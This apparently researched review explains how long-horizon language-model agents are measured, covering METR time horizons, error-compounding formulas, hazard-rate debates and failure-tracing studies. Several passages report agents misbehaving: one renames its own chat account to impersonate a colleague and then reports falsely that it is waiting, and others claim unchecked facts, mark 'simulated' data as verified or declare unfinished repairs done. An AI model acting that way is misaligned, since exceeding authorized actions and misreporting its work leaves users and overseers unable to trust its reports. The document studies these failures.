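# Agentic capability in frontier language models: what keeps a model on task over long horizons, and how it is measured

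## What a language-model agent is and what counts as a long task

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it can answer a question, but it can't open a file, run a program or find out whether its answer worked. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, the result comes back as text, and the model chooses again. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and repair software, work this way. So do agents that browse the web or update business records.

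Agentic capability is how well a language-model agent gets work done, as opposed to how well the model answers questions. The two are related, but a model that excels at hard questions can still lose track of a job that takes several hundred actions, each depending on the ones before.

### One bug, step by step

Suppose a developer gives an agent unfamiliar code for an online shop and asks it only to find out why discounted orders sometimes come out a cent too high and to fix the error.

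The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, acts first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex. The scaffold assembles a prompt containing the developer's instruction, standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, the folders it may write to, and the directory it is working in. It sends the prompt as text to the service that runs the model. The service translates the text into tokens, the numbers that stand for words and pieces of words in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens in response, and the service turns them back into text for the scaffold.

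The model's output is either a final message to the developer or a tool call, which is a request for the scaffold to do something. Here the first output would probably be a request to list the files. The scaffold, not the model, runs the command, adds the list of files to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One model output and the result the scaffold returns make one step.

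In the second step, the model might search the code for the word "discount". In the third, it might open the file that turns up, and in the fourth, run the shop's existing tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. One test fails, and the failure points to a rounding rule. The model edits the rule and runs the tests again. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence, in which the agent reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, fixes a problem found by a style checker, runs the tests once more, and commits the change.

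Now suppose the discount test passes after the edit, but a refund test that passed before fails because the refund code relied on the old rounding. The developer's instruction didn't mention refunds, so the agent learns that they matter only from this test result. To choose a sensible next step, it has to connect the new failure with the edit it made two steps earlier. This kind of dependence between steps is common in agent work. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides that work into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

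How many steps a request takes varies a lot. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a page of developer documentation, puts a question about which files are present at two or three passes through the loop, and a request to restructure a module and update its tests at dozens of tool calls. (Anthropic calls each pass a "turn". Bolin uses the same word for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so a published count of turns means little until one knows whose turns they are.)

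The prompt grows at every step because each result is added to the end. Bolin acknowledges that the total text Codex sends therefore grows with the square of the conversation's length, although caching, which reuses earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the prompt, keeps the computation needed to run the model closer to linear. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill this window. Codex then replaces the conversation so far with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and continues.

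The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I corrected the rounding rule and updated the refund code." Nothing in the loop itself establishes that the message is true. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, its model Claude stops work on an ordinary request when it judges the task complete or needs more context, and the user gets back "something it believes works". Determining whether the work succeeded requires a verifier, an automatic check on the result. SWE-bench, a widely used set of software-repair tasks, runs tests against the code after the agent has modified it, as described in *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026). *Work Agents* distinguishes checks that the agent makes while it works, whose results can still change what it does, from checks that the requester or a benchmark makes afterwards. In the shop example, the agent's own test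 runs are the first kind. A benchmark would run its verifier on the finished code and mark the whole run, from instruction to final result, as a pass or a fail.

The model and its harness together produced that result, and researchers disagree about whether the word "agent" covers both. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, counts the model and the way it is prompted as the agent and treats the harness as separate. Xu and colleagues include the harness. The distinction matters because the survey reports, as a recurring finding in the literature, that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Scores attributed to a model on long tasks nearly always measure the model and harness together.

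### Long in steps, tokens, hours or consequences

A programmer who had never seen the shop's code might need an hour to fix the bug. The agent might need fifteen steps, sixty thousand tokens and five minutes. It might also change nothing outside its own copy of the code until a person approved the fix. All of these are measures of length, and a task that is long by one measure can easily be short by another.

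Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions needed to get from the starting state to completion. They treat the horizon as a property of the task, the context window as a property of the model, and memory as a property of the whole system. Memory here means whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Each can vary without the others. For example, a scaffold that summarizes aggressively can let a model with a small context window complete a task of many steps, and a model with an enormous window may still start every session with no information from earlier ones.

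Tokens measure how much text the model processes, which doesn't necessarily reflect how hard the task is. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple. Task length can also be measured in hours. RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, sets time budgets of up to eight hours. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic was reporting by late 2025 that Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat application. Running time depends on how much the agent gets done, but also on how fast the provider's computers produce tokens and how long the agent waits for other programs.

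The number of actions that change something outside the agent is easy to overlook but can matter more than any of these. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) opens with a run from a simulated software company. The agent was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository over the company chat, then copy the repository and start a server. Because it was logged into the chat as an administrator, it could open the user administration page, where it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague while addressing it to Alex. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes with nothing copied.

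Only two of those 98 actions, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent, and they caused all of the damage. Rolling the agent back to an earlier state would not have restored the old account name, because the name was stored in the chat system. Wang and colleagues specify a task by its goal, the actions it authorizes, the conditions that must hold throughout, and its budget. Changing the user directory was not an authorized action, so the agent broke the terms of the task as well as failing to copy the repository. It would have broken them even if the colleague had replied with the address and the agent had reached the goal.

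### The length a task needs and the length a run turns out to have

That run also shows the problem with judging a task's difficulty from the length of its log. The task needed only a handful of operations (find Alex in the directory, ask, read the answer, copy the repository, start the server), but the run took 98. Wang and colleagues call the number of operations a task needs its required horizon, and the number a run takes its realized horizon. In their example, repeated failures turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so observed length often reflects error.

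In the shop example, an agent that goes straight to the rounding rule might finish in a dozen steps. One that starts by editing the checkout page, breaks it, misreads the error message and has to undo its edits could take fifty. If both succeed, they score the same. A report that an agent ran for 400 steps may therefore describe a demanding task or a simple one that went badly. Step counts, token counts and running time all have this problem because they measure what happened in a run rather than how demanding the task was.

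A task's required horizon, the number of steps needed to complete it, doesn't depend on how a particular agent performs, but it is hard to pin down because it depends on the tools the scaffold provides. For example, searching a codebase of forty files might take one command, or forty steps if the agent has to open each file separately. The time a skilled person needs for the task doesn't depend on the agent's performance or on how the scaffold divides work into steps. However, human time is only a proxy for whatever makes the task hard for a machine.

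### Why a thousand short tasks don't make a long one

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, uses human time to measure task length in its widely cited work. Total hours alone do not make a task long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand mathematics problems that each take a person an hour. METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people, or a thousand separate calls to a model, could split up the problems and solve them without communicating. Similarly, finding a few facts buried in ten million words involves a very large number of tokens, but the job can still be divided into independent pieces.

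METR's contrasting example is debugging a complex system over several hours, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The refund failure in the shop is a small example of this. Wang and colleagues similarly define a task as long-horizon when its outcome materially depends on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering over repeated interactions.

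A mistake can do more damage when later steps depend on it. An agent that solves nine in ten of 1,000 separate mathematics problems gets about 900 right, and an error on one problem doesn't affect the others. If each problem needed the answer to the one before, a single early error could spoil almost everything after it.

Real work mostly falls somewhere between these cases. METR's condition is that a task can't be *trivially* split into independent pieces, and the word "trivially" matters. Xu and colleagues mention an assignment that calls for an updated workbook, a report and matching changes to business records. Three people could each take one part, but someone would have to make sure the parts agree. For an agent, the length of such a job depends on how much of that agreement it can check at the end and how much it has to keep track of throughout.

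### The time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR put the 50% time horizon of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This means the agent had about even odds of completing tasks that would take a skilled person that long, if the person came to them fresh, as a new hire or a freelancer would. The time horizon is so often misread as the length of time an agent can run that METR's list of frequently asked questions begins with this mistake. The agent's own working time is normally much shorter. According to METR, agents are typically several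 times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and have less to look up.

Running time can also be mistaken for a time horizon. Claude's 30 hours of unattended work is a running time, and nobody can convert it into a time horizon without knowing how long a person would have needed for the same application and how often Claude would succeed at jobs of that size. Chen and colleagues give "autonomy time" as another name for the time horizon, which could easily be misread as running time.

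METR's chart of these figures records performance on a particular collection of tasks, not how many jobs a model could take over. People have read much more into it, and MIT Technology Review called it "the most misunderstood graph in AI". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that enthusiasts have taken it as a sign that machines able to do most of what skilled people do are close at hand, while others have taken it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. It also reports that chief executives have changed strategy because they expect that AI could replace whole departments.

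### Answering, reasoning and acting

The shop's bug can also show the difference between three abilities that are conflated in talk about how capable a model is. If the model is given the faulty function in a prompt and must identify the error at once, with no written working and no tools, the answer shows its single-pass performance. If it can write out several pages of reasoning first, it may catch things it would otherwise have missed, but it still has only the text it started with. If it works in the loop with the whole codebase, it has to find the function first. What it finds depends on where it looks, its edits change the code it will read later, and an unjustified assumption at step three may not cause visible trouble until step thirty.

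Neither "agent" nor "long task" has a sharp boundary. Xu and colleagues treat a system that answers a question from supplied documents as the minimal case of an agent, one that reads its workspace but never alters it. Tasks become more demanding as more of the outcome depends on what earlier actions retrieved or changed.

Chen and colleagues use the term "horizon gap" for the shortfall that appears when a model that is strong at single steps has to complete a long task reliably. They describe models that solve remarkable problems in a single pass but, when a job takes hours, lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished repair done, or drift from the goal. They consider the gap the main obstacle to dependable use of agents in practice. The term leaves the cause open. Staying on task might be a separate skill, which a model can lack while being strong at everything else. Or long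 tasks might simply offer more chances for the same mistakes a model makes on short ones, in which case a model that makes fewer mistakes of any kind should get better at long tasks without learning a special skill.

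## Step errors, recovery and general capability

If long tasks only give an agent more chances to make ordinary mistakes, a short formula should predict its success on a long task from its reliability on single steps. Real agents deviate from the formula's predictions in several ways, and those deviations are the main evidence on whether staying on task is a separate skill.

### How step errors compound

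The step error rate, e, is the chance that a given step introduces a mistake that will make the task fail unless the agent repairs it. Suppose at first that the agent never repairs a mistake and that every step carries the same risk, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent's chance of getting through n steps is then (1 − e)^n. At an error rate of 1%, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten steps and a 37% chance of getting through a hundred.

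The longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate q has n steps, where (1 − e)^n = q and e is the per-step error rate. Solving for n gives n = ln q / ln(1 − e). For small error rates, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so n is about ln(1/q)/e. At a 50% success rate, ln(1/q) is 0.693, so an agent with a 1% error rate can complete about 69 steps, and one with a 0.1% error rate about 693.

| Step error rate | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
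|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a benchmark of single steps, but it makes the length of task the agent can complete ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this result, from Sinha and colleagues (2026), to explain why time horizons have grown exponentially. Error rates typically fall as a power of the computing power that goes into a model. Developers have increased that computing power exponentially, so error rates fall exponentially over time. The length of task an agent can complete is inversely proportional to its error rate, so it rises exponentially.

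Whether a small gain matters then depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the agent's code each time it completes work that would take a human a few hours, and wants fewer faults per check. For this engineer, the value of further improvements shrinks towards zero as the success rate nears 100%. The other wants the agent to finish the longest possible jobs within some tolerance for error, and values each cut in the error rate as much as the last.

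Increased scale alone does not explain the speed of progress. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly ninety times more training compute, if errors follow the scaling law from the Chinchilla study of language-model training. METR (2026) found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but nobody's compute grew ninetyfold in each of those periods, even counting more efficient algorithms. Something else must also have reduced errors, or agents must have repaired more of them.

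### What repair is worth

In the shop example, the agent broke the refund code, saw a test fail and fixed it. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors within the same run, unrepaired errors arrive at a rate of e(1 − r) per step, which replaces e in the formula. With e at 1% and r at 90%, this rate is 0.1%. The agent then reaches 693 steps instead of 69, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

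Over a run of 693 steps, such an agent makes about seven serious mistakes. It has a 90% chance of catching each one, so it catches all seven a little under half the time. Repairs take five steps each and lengthen the run by only 5%.

A given improvement in recovery extends an agent's reach more when recovery is already good. Going from repairing no errors to repairing half of them doubles reach, as does going from 90% to 95%. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. An agent that makes more errors can therefore do much better on long tasks if it repairs more of them. An agent that errs on 0.5% of steps and repairs none of its errors reaches 139 steps at even odds, far fewer than one that errs on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors.

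All of this assumes that a mistake leaves some visible trace and that the agent can undo it. A bug that makes a test fail meets both conditions, but an agent can't unsend a message to the wrong colleague.

Recovery from errors is the obvious candidate for a separate long-task skill, since a model that must answer in a single pass can't go back and fix its mistakes. But you can't tell from a time horizon alone whether it came from careful steps or good repairs, because both have the same effect in the formula.

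### The half-life argument

Nobody has a clean count of the steps in METR's tasks, so testing the formula on them requires another unit. The philosopher Toby Ord replaced steps with minutes of human working time in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing during the next minute of the task, given that it hasn't failed yet, is always the same.

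If an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing per unit of time, is constant, its success rate falls with task length along the same curve as radioactive decay, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success. On Ord's account, this is why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't do a sixteen-hour task equally reliably by working for eight hours twice. It has a 50% chance of completing the first eight hours and a 25% chance of completing all sixteen. Dividing the work into smaller steps makes no difference, so a sixty-minute task and a chain of six ten-minute tasks are equally hard.

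Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's S-shaped curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which any one failure makes the whole task fail, and that agents of the time weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The second inference is weaker than the first. An agent that consistently repairs nine in ten of its errors also has a constant hazard rate, just a lower one than if it repaired none. The shape of the curve would show recovery only if the agent's ability to recover changed during the task.

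In METR's data, human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under a constant hazard rate implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. Another explanation he gave is that the human curve pools people of different ability, which would make it decline more slowly than a single constant hazard rate predicts even if each person failed at a constant rate.

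### The gap between 50% and 80%

The formula predicts that the 50% horizon is ln 2 / ln 1.25, or about 3.1, times as long as the 80% horizon, whatever the error rate. For a better agent, both horizons should be longer, but the ratio between them should be the same.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord considered the ratio of 3.9 close enough to the formula's prediction, given the noise. GPT-5's horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5, according to figures that tdo (2025) recorded in *tdko's Shortform* from METR's evaluation report. In December 2025 METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reports these figures. From the 50% horizon,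 the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR found.

A constant error rate doesn't fit Opus 4.5's results, even allowing for measurement uncertainty. METR's 95% confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because its suite had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. A constant error rate would make the 50% horizon about three times the 80% horizon, but even the bottom of that range is four times the 80% estimate. Opus 4.5 failed short tasks far more often than a single error rate consistent with its success on long ones would predict.

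The risk of failure may fall as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model the lifetimes of patients and machine parts. It adds a shape parameter, k, to the constant-hazard curve. A k of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, a k above 1 means the rate rises over time, and a k below 1 means it falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. He took this to mean that agents overcome problems as they go, and that people do so better.

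In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reversed his earlier view and accepted that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The Weibull curve also allows wider gaps between the two horizons, since the expected ratio becomes 3.1 raised to the power 1/k. A k of 0.6 gives a ratio of 6.6, and the human value of 0.37 gives about 21. The ratio that METR reported for Opus 4.5 would require a k of about 0.48. But when Hamilton added that model to his data, its k was similar to other agents', and its overall hazard had dropped to around the human level. Ord said he was "pretty puzzled" by this and suspected noise.

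The data also can't show a hazard rate directly, because METR scores each run as a pass or a fail and doesn't record when it went wrong. Hamilton's curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks. A hazard rate that falls during each run would produce such curves, but so would a mixture of tasks that differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a footnote to his original paper.

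Whether GPT-5 completes a task of about two hours depends mostly on the particular task. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, and METR typically runs the agent six times on each. If every run had been an independent coin flip, all six would have had the same result on about 3% of tasks, rather than the roughly two-thirds observed.

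Variation in task difficulty increases the ratio between the task lengths at which an agent succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% step error rate on half of all tasks and a 1% rate on the other half, and never recovers from errors. Overall, it succeeds 80% of the time at 44 steps and 50% of the time at about 180, a ratio of 4.1. Either half alone would give a ratio of 3.1. If the error rate on the harder half is 5%, the ratio is nearly 6. As tasks get longer, more of the successes come from the easier half, so the agent seems to become more reliable per step even though its error rate on each half stays the same.

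Careless failures on trivial tasks also increase the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. In a note on the assumptions behind its estimates, METR (2026) changed every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The fitted 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit a few odd failures on easy tasks. Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people also increase the ratio.

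The falling hazard rate is weak evidence for recovery because a wide gap can arise in so many ways. It also leaves the curve almost unknown at high reliability. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, with each fitting better for seven of the fourteen models he compared, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon on Hamilton's curve is a twentieth as long as on METR's. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at very high reliability would take more than 10,000 tasks.

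### Whether one mistake makes the next more likely

The simple formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. Differences between tasks make it too pessimistic about long tasks, while early mistakes that raise the chance of later ones make it too optimistic.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test by Sinha and colleagues of whether errors in earlier outputs make a model less accurate later. The model had to keep track of a changing state over many turns. The researchers held constant the turn tested and the format of the preceding record, and varied only the number of errors in the earlier outputs in that record. The model was more accurate on the next turn when the record contained fewer errors. The length of the history was the same, so its contents must have made the difference. The task was synthetic, so the test doesn't show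 how large the effect is in ordinary agent work.

ChainSWE, a benchmark of software repairs that build on one another, is closer to ordinary work. Its 100 chains contain 304 issues from 54 projects. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. In the benchmark's baseline setting, 318 of 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same systems could solve from the correct version, so nearly half of those failures can't be attributed to the difficulty of the bug itself.

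The SWE-Milestone benchmark divides the development of seven software projects into 98 milestones. Reported scores are around 80% or higher when agents attempt each milestone from a prepared snapshot of the code, but the best score is 38% when they must continue from their own earlier code. One agent working on the scikit-learn library scored 93.2% from snapshots and 21.1% in the continuous version. Some of this drop would occur even if agents had no particular weakness on long tasks, because a milestone that depends on an unfinished one is likely to fail too.

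### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a way to separate the ordinary compounding of errors from other causes of failure on long tasks. Researchers would divide a task into stages, each with its own test of success. They would start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages correctly completed, and measure how often it passes. Multiplying those rates gives the expected success rate on the whole task. The same agent, with the same tools and prompt, would then attempt the whole task from start to finish. The horizon residual is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the expected success rate to the observed one.

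In their example, an agent has to make four independent repairs to some code and succeeds on each one 80% of the time. Compounding alone predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8^4, or 41%, of its runs. If it does so in only 10%, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, and the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its short-stage results predict. A residual of zero would mean that the agent does as well as compounding predicts, and a negative one would mean that it does better, perhaps because it fixes earlier mistakes.

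Researchers can also use the residual to find where the trouble appears, by measuring the pass rate at each stage of the full run and splitting the residual into one term per stage. In the example, the terms might be 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which would point to the third repair. But a mistake that surfaces in the third repair may have been made in the first, so the stage with the largest term isn't necessarily the one to fix.

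The residual can depend on how researchers set up the stages. Telling the agent what each stage requires spares it some of the planning it would have to do in the full run. A fresh context window removes the clutter of earlier work, which may be what the researchers want to test. If every stage gets its own budget, the agent may have more time in total than it would in one run. Peng and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation under several reasonable set-ups and trusting the sign of the residual only if it stays the same.

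Measuring the shortfall precisely also takes many trials. With fifty trials at each of the four stages and fifty full runs, the paper's approximate formula gives the residual of 1.41 a standard error of about 0.45, so the shortfall could plausibly be anything from a factor of under two to a factor of ten. Grading errors add more noise. In an audit the paper cites, reviewers disagreed with 32.4% of the verdicts from tests inherited from real code changes, compared with 1.4% for tests that people had written for the purpose.

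Nobody has published a horizon residual measured by the full procedure. Peng and colleagues reviewed nine related studies and found each component of the procedure in at least one of them, but no study combined them all. ChainSWE compares clean and inherited code but doesn't compute an expected score for a whole chain. SWE-Milestone doesn't multiply its separate scores along the milestones' dependency order. Their results make a positive residual likely in software work, where agents inherit their own code, but don't show how large it is.

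### Minutes in a single pass, days in the loop

Researchers have also estimated time horizons for models answering in a single pass, without written reasoning or tools. They use short-answer benchmarks that cover competition mathematics, science questions, puzzles and code reading, among other tasks, along with estimates of how long each problem takes a person. By this measure, GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about 3 minutes, with a 95% interval from under one minute to about an hour.

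OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, too high for the suite to measure its horizon well. The fitted curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra scored near the maximum, instead of adding hypothetical ones, gives about 9 minutes.

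Nobody has checked whether Astra would score zero on long problems, and the fit on the real tasks doesn't predict that it would. Its results also vary by subject, and a single figure for single-pass ability hides most of that variation. Separate estimates for each benchmark run from 15 seconds on KenKen number puzzles to more than two hours on judging from another agent's actions whether it is carrying out sabotage.

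All of these estimates are far shorter than the tasks the same kind of model can complete as an agent. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that by METR's November 2026 update GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Forty hours is more than 120 times 19 minutes. If an agent had a 50% chance of getting through each 19 minutes of work, it would have to succeed more than 120 times in a row, and under a constant hazard rate dividing the work into smaller pieces wouldn't improve its chances. Written reasoning, tool results and the repair of mistakes must account for nearly all of the difference.

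The comparison is rough, because the two suites contain different kinds of problem. A person's forty hours also include a lot of typing, reading and waiting, which take a model little time. The comparison shows that the loop matters, but not that some models are especially good at using it. Astra scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 29 of 37 single-pass benchmarks and lower on four, so a general improvement could have lengthened both horizons.

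### Does general capability predict long-task performance?

If staying on task were a separate ability, models of equal general strength should sometimes differ widely on long tasks. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, has the most data on this. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on dozens of benchmarks into one number. Models that rank high on one benchmark mostly rank high on others. Among benchmarks with enough models in common to compare, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, such as mathematics and coding.

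The index also tracks METR's time horizon closely, accounting for 92% of its variation (R² = 0.92) according to Aigazine, a news aggregator. Anthropic publishes a chart of its own version of the index, built partly from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off that chart and reports an R² above 0.99 against the logarithm of the 50% horizon.

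These correlations are less impressive than they look because METR's measurements run from GPT-2, released in 2019, to the newest models, and a 2025 model beats a 2019 one on practically any test. Epoch itself warns that a wide spread of release dates inflates correlations of this kind. A better test is whether the index can predict the horizon of a new model among its contemporaries. The index predicted about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, and METR measured nearly five, although 2.6 hours lies well inside METR's interval. Anthropic's version of the index implied 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR lists that model among those without a published horizon, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was using in May 2026.

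Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for what remains in benchmark scores after general capability. It used principal component analysis, which finds the few underlying dimensions along which a table of scores varies most. The first dimension, on which every benchmark counts positively, captured about half the variation. The second was only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models that rank high on it do well at office work in a simulated company, at operating a computer and at building factories in the video game Factorio. They do badly, for their general level, on questions about videos, on a test of visual physics and on the hardest tier of a research-mathematics benchmark.

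The second dimension looks like an agentic ability separate from mathematics and vision, but the five models that ranked highest on it were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, which is why the title calls it "Claudiness". GPT-5 ranked lowest, yet it had the longest time horizon of any model METR had measured when it came out. So whatever the dimension measures, a model can score low on it and still lead on long tasks if its general capability is high enough.

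Epoch considers two explanations for why the first dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and rise together only because developers pay to improve them all at once. The second dimension slightly favours the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

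The number of dimensions an analysis finds depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that different analyses have found one, two or three, and that Epoch's benchmarks were mostly reasoning and mathematics. Researchers who fitted four dimensions to a larger collection, including human scores, found that benchmarks of long tasks defined a separate dimension. However, their table of scores was only 6% full, and repeated runs produced different dimensions until they added assumptions about how people and successive models should rank.

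The Claude pattern has held up, at least in part. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that Claude models still scored above their general index on software engineering, as most earlier generations had. Their deficit in mathematics was shrinking, and Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general score. So a model can keep its lead in agentic work while it catches up in mathematics. That fits better with Anthropic having chosen to train one ability first than with a trade-off between the two.

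## How agents lose track of a long task

Researchers have to read the log step by step to find where a run went wrong, because the pass or fail at the end doesn't show this. In 2026, several groups did so for thousands of runs.

### Where errors enter

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", traced the errors in 95 other failed runs to their origin. In most of these runs, several agents worked together on a question that called for web searches or short programs. An instance of Claude read each log in full and recorded the earliest error whose consequences lasted to the end of the run, the step at which the failure became visible, and anything in between that contradicted the error.

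The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. Many runs were short, so this gap was typically five or six steps, but the longest gap was 126 steps.

In 42% of the runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In another 26%, an agent stated a fact or result that it had never looked up. In 11%, an agent misread or overlooked an observation. The remaining errors came mostly from garbled handoffs between agents, faulty tools and defective instructions.

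In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven of them. In 41 runs the evidence reached an agent that never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but continued without acting on it. One verifier agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem rarely helped. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, but the response did not fully remove the error in any of them. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the underlying belief.

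Wang and colleagues also judged which remedies would have addressed each error. An independent judge that read the unused evidence would have addressed it in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task's terms at the start would have done so in 67%. Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the fault lay in the plan or the instructions, which a restored agent would follow again. They based these judgments on logs and did not rerun the agents with the remedies in place.

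People checked only a few of Claude's labels by hand. But human annotators had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 52 of those. A bigger limitation is that the sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show whether successful agents ignore contrary evidence just as often.

### One wrong assumption, from step 2 to step 23

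Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, compared failed and successful runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. They collected 1,794 runs from seven 2025 models in three scaffolds. Claude drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each run and settled the labels. Of the 1,184 failed runs, half had made the decisive error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

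The most common cause was a false premise, an assumption about the task or environment that the agent never checked. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the Git program tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command left it outside the repository but printed nothing, just as a successful move would have, and the agent carried on as if it were inside. At step 6 it ran a Git command to create a branch, again saw no output, and began to build the site.

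From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote every page in the wrong folder and got no error messages. At step 23 it tried to commit the finished files, which failed because the folder was not in a Git repository. Printing the name of the current folder after step 2 would have exposed the mistake. Zhao and colleagues put the point of no return at step 6, but they define that point by what the agent went on to do, so moving the finished pages into the repository might still have saved the task.

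Errors alone don't separate failed runs from successful ones, since 71% of successful runs also contained at least one. Visible error signals appeared about equally often in both. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in only 37% of failed runs. Part of that gap comes from the counting method, because a run lost by step 12 leaves the agent little time to respond.

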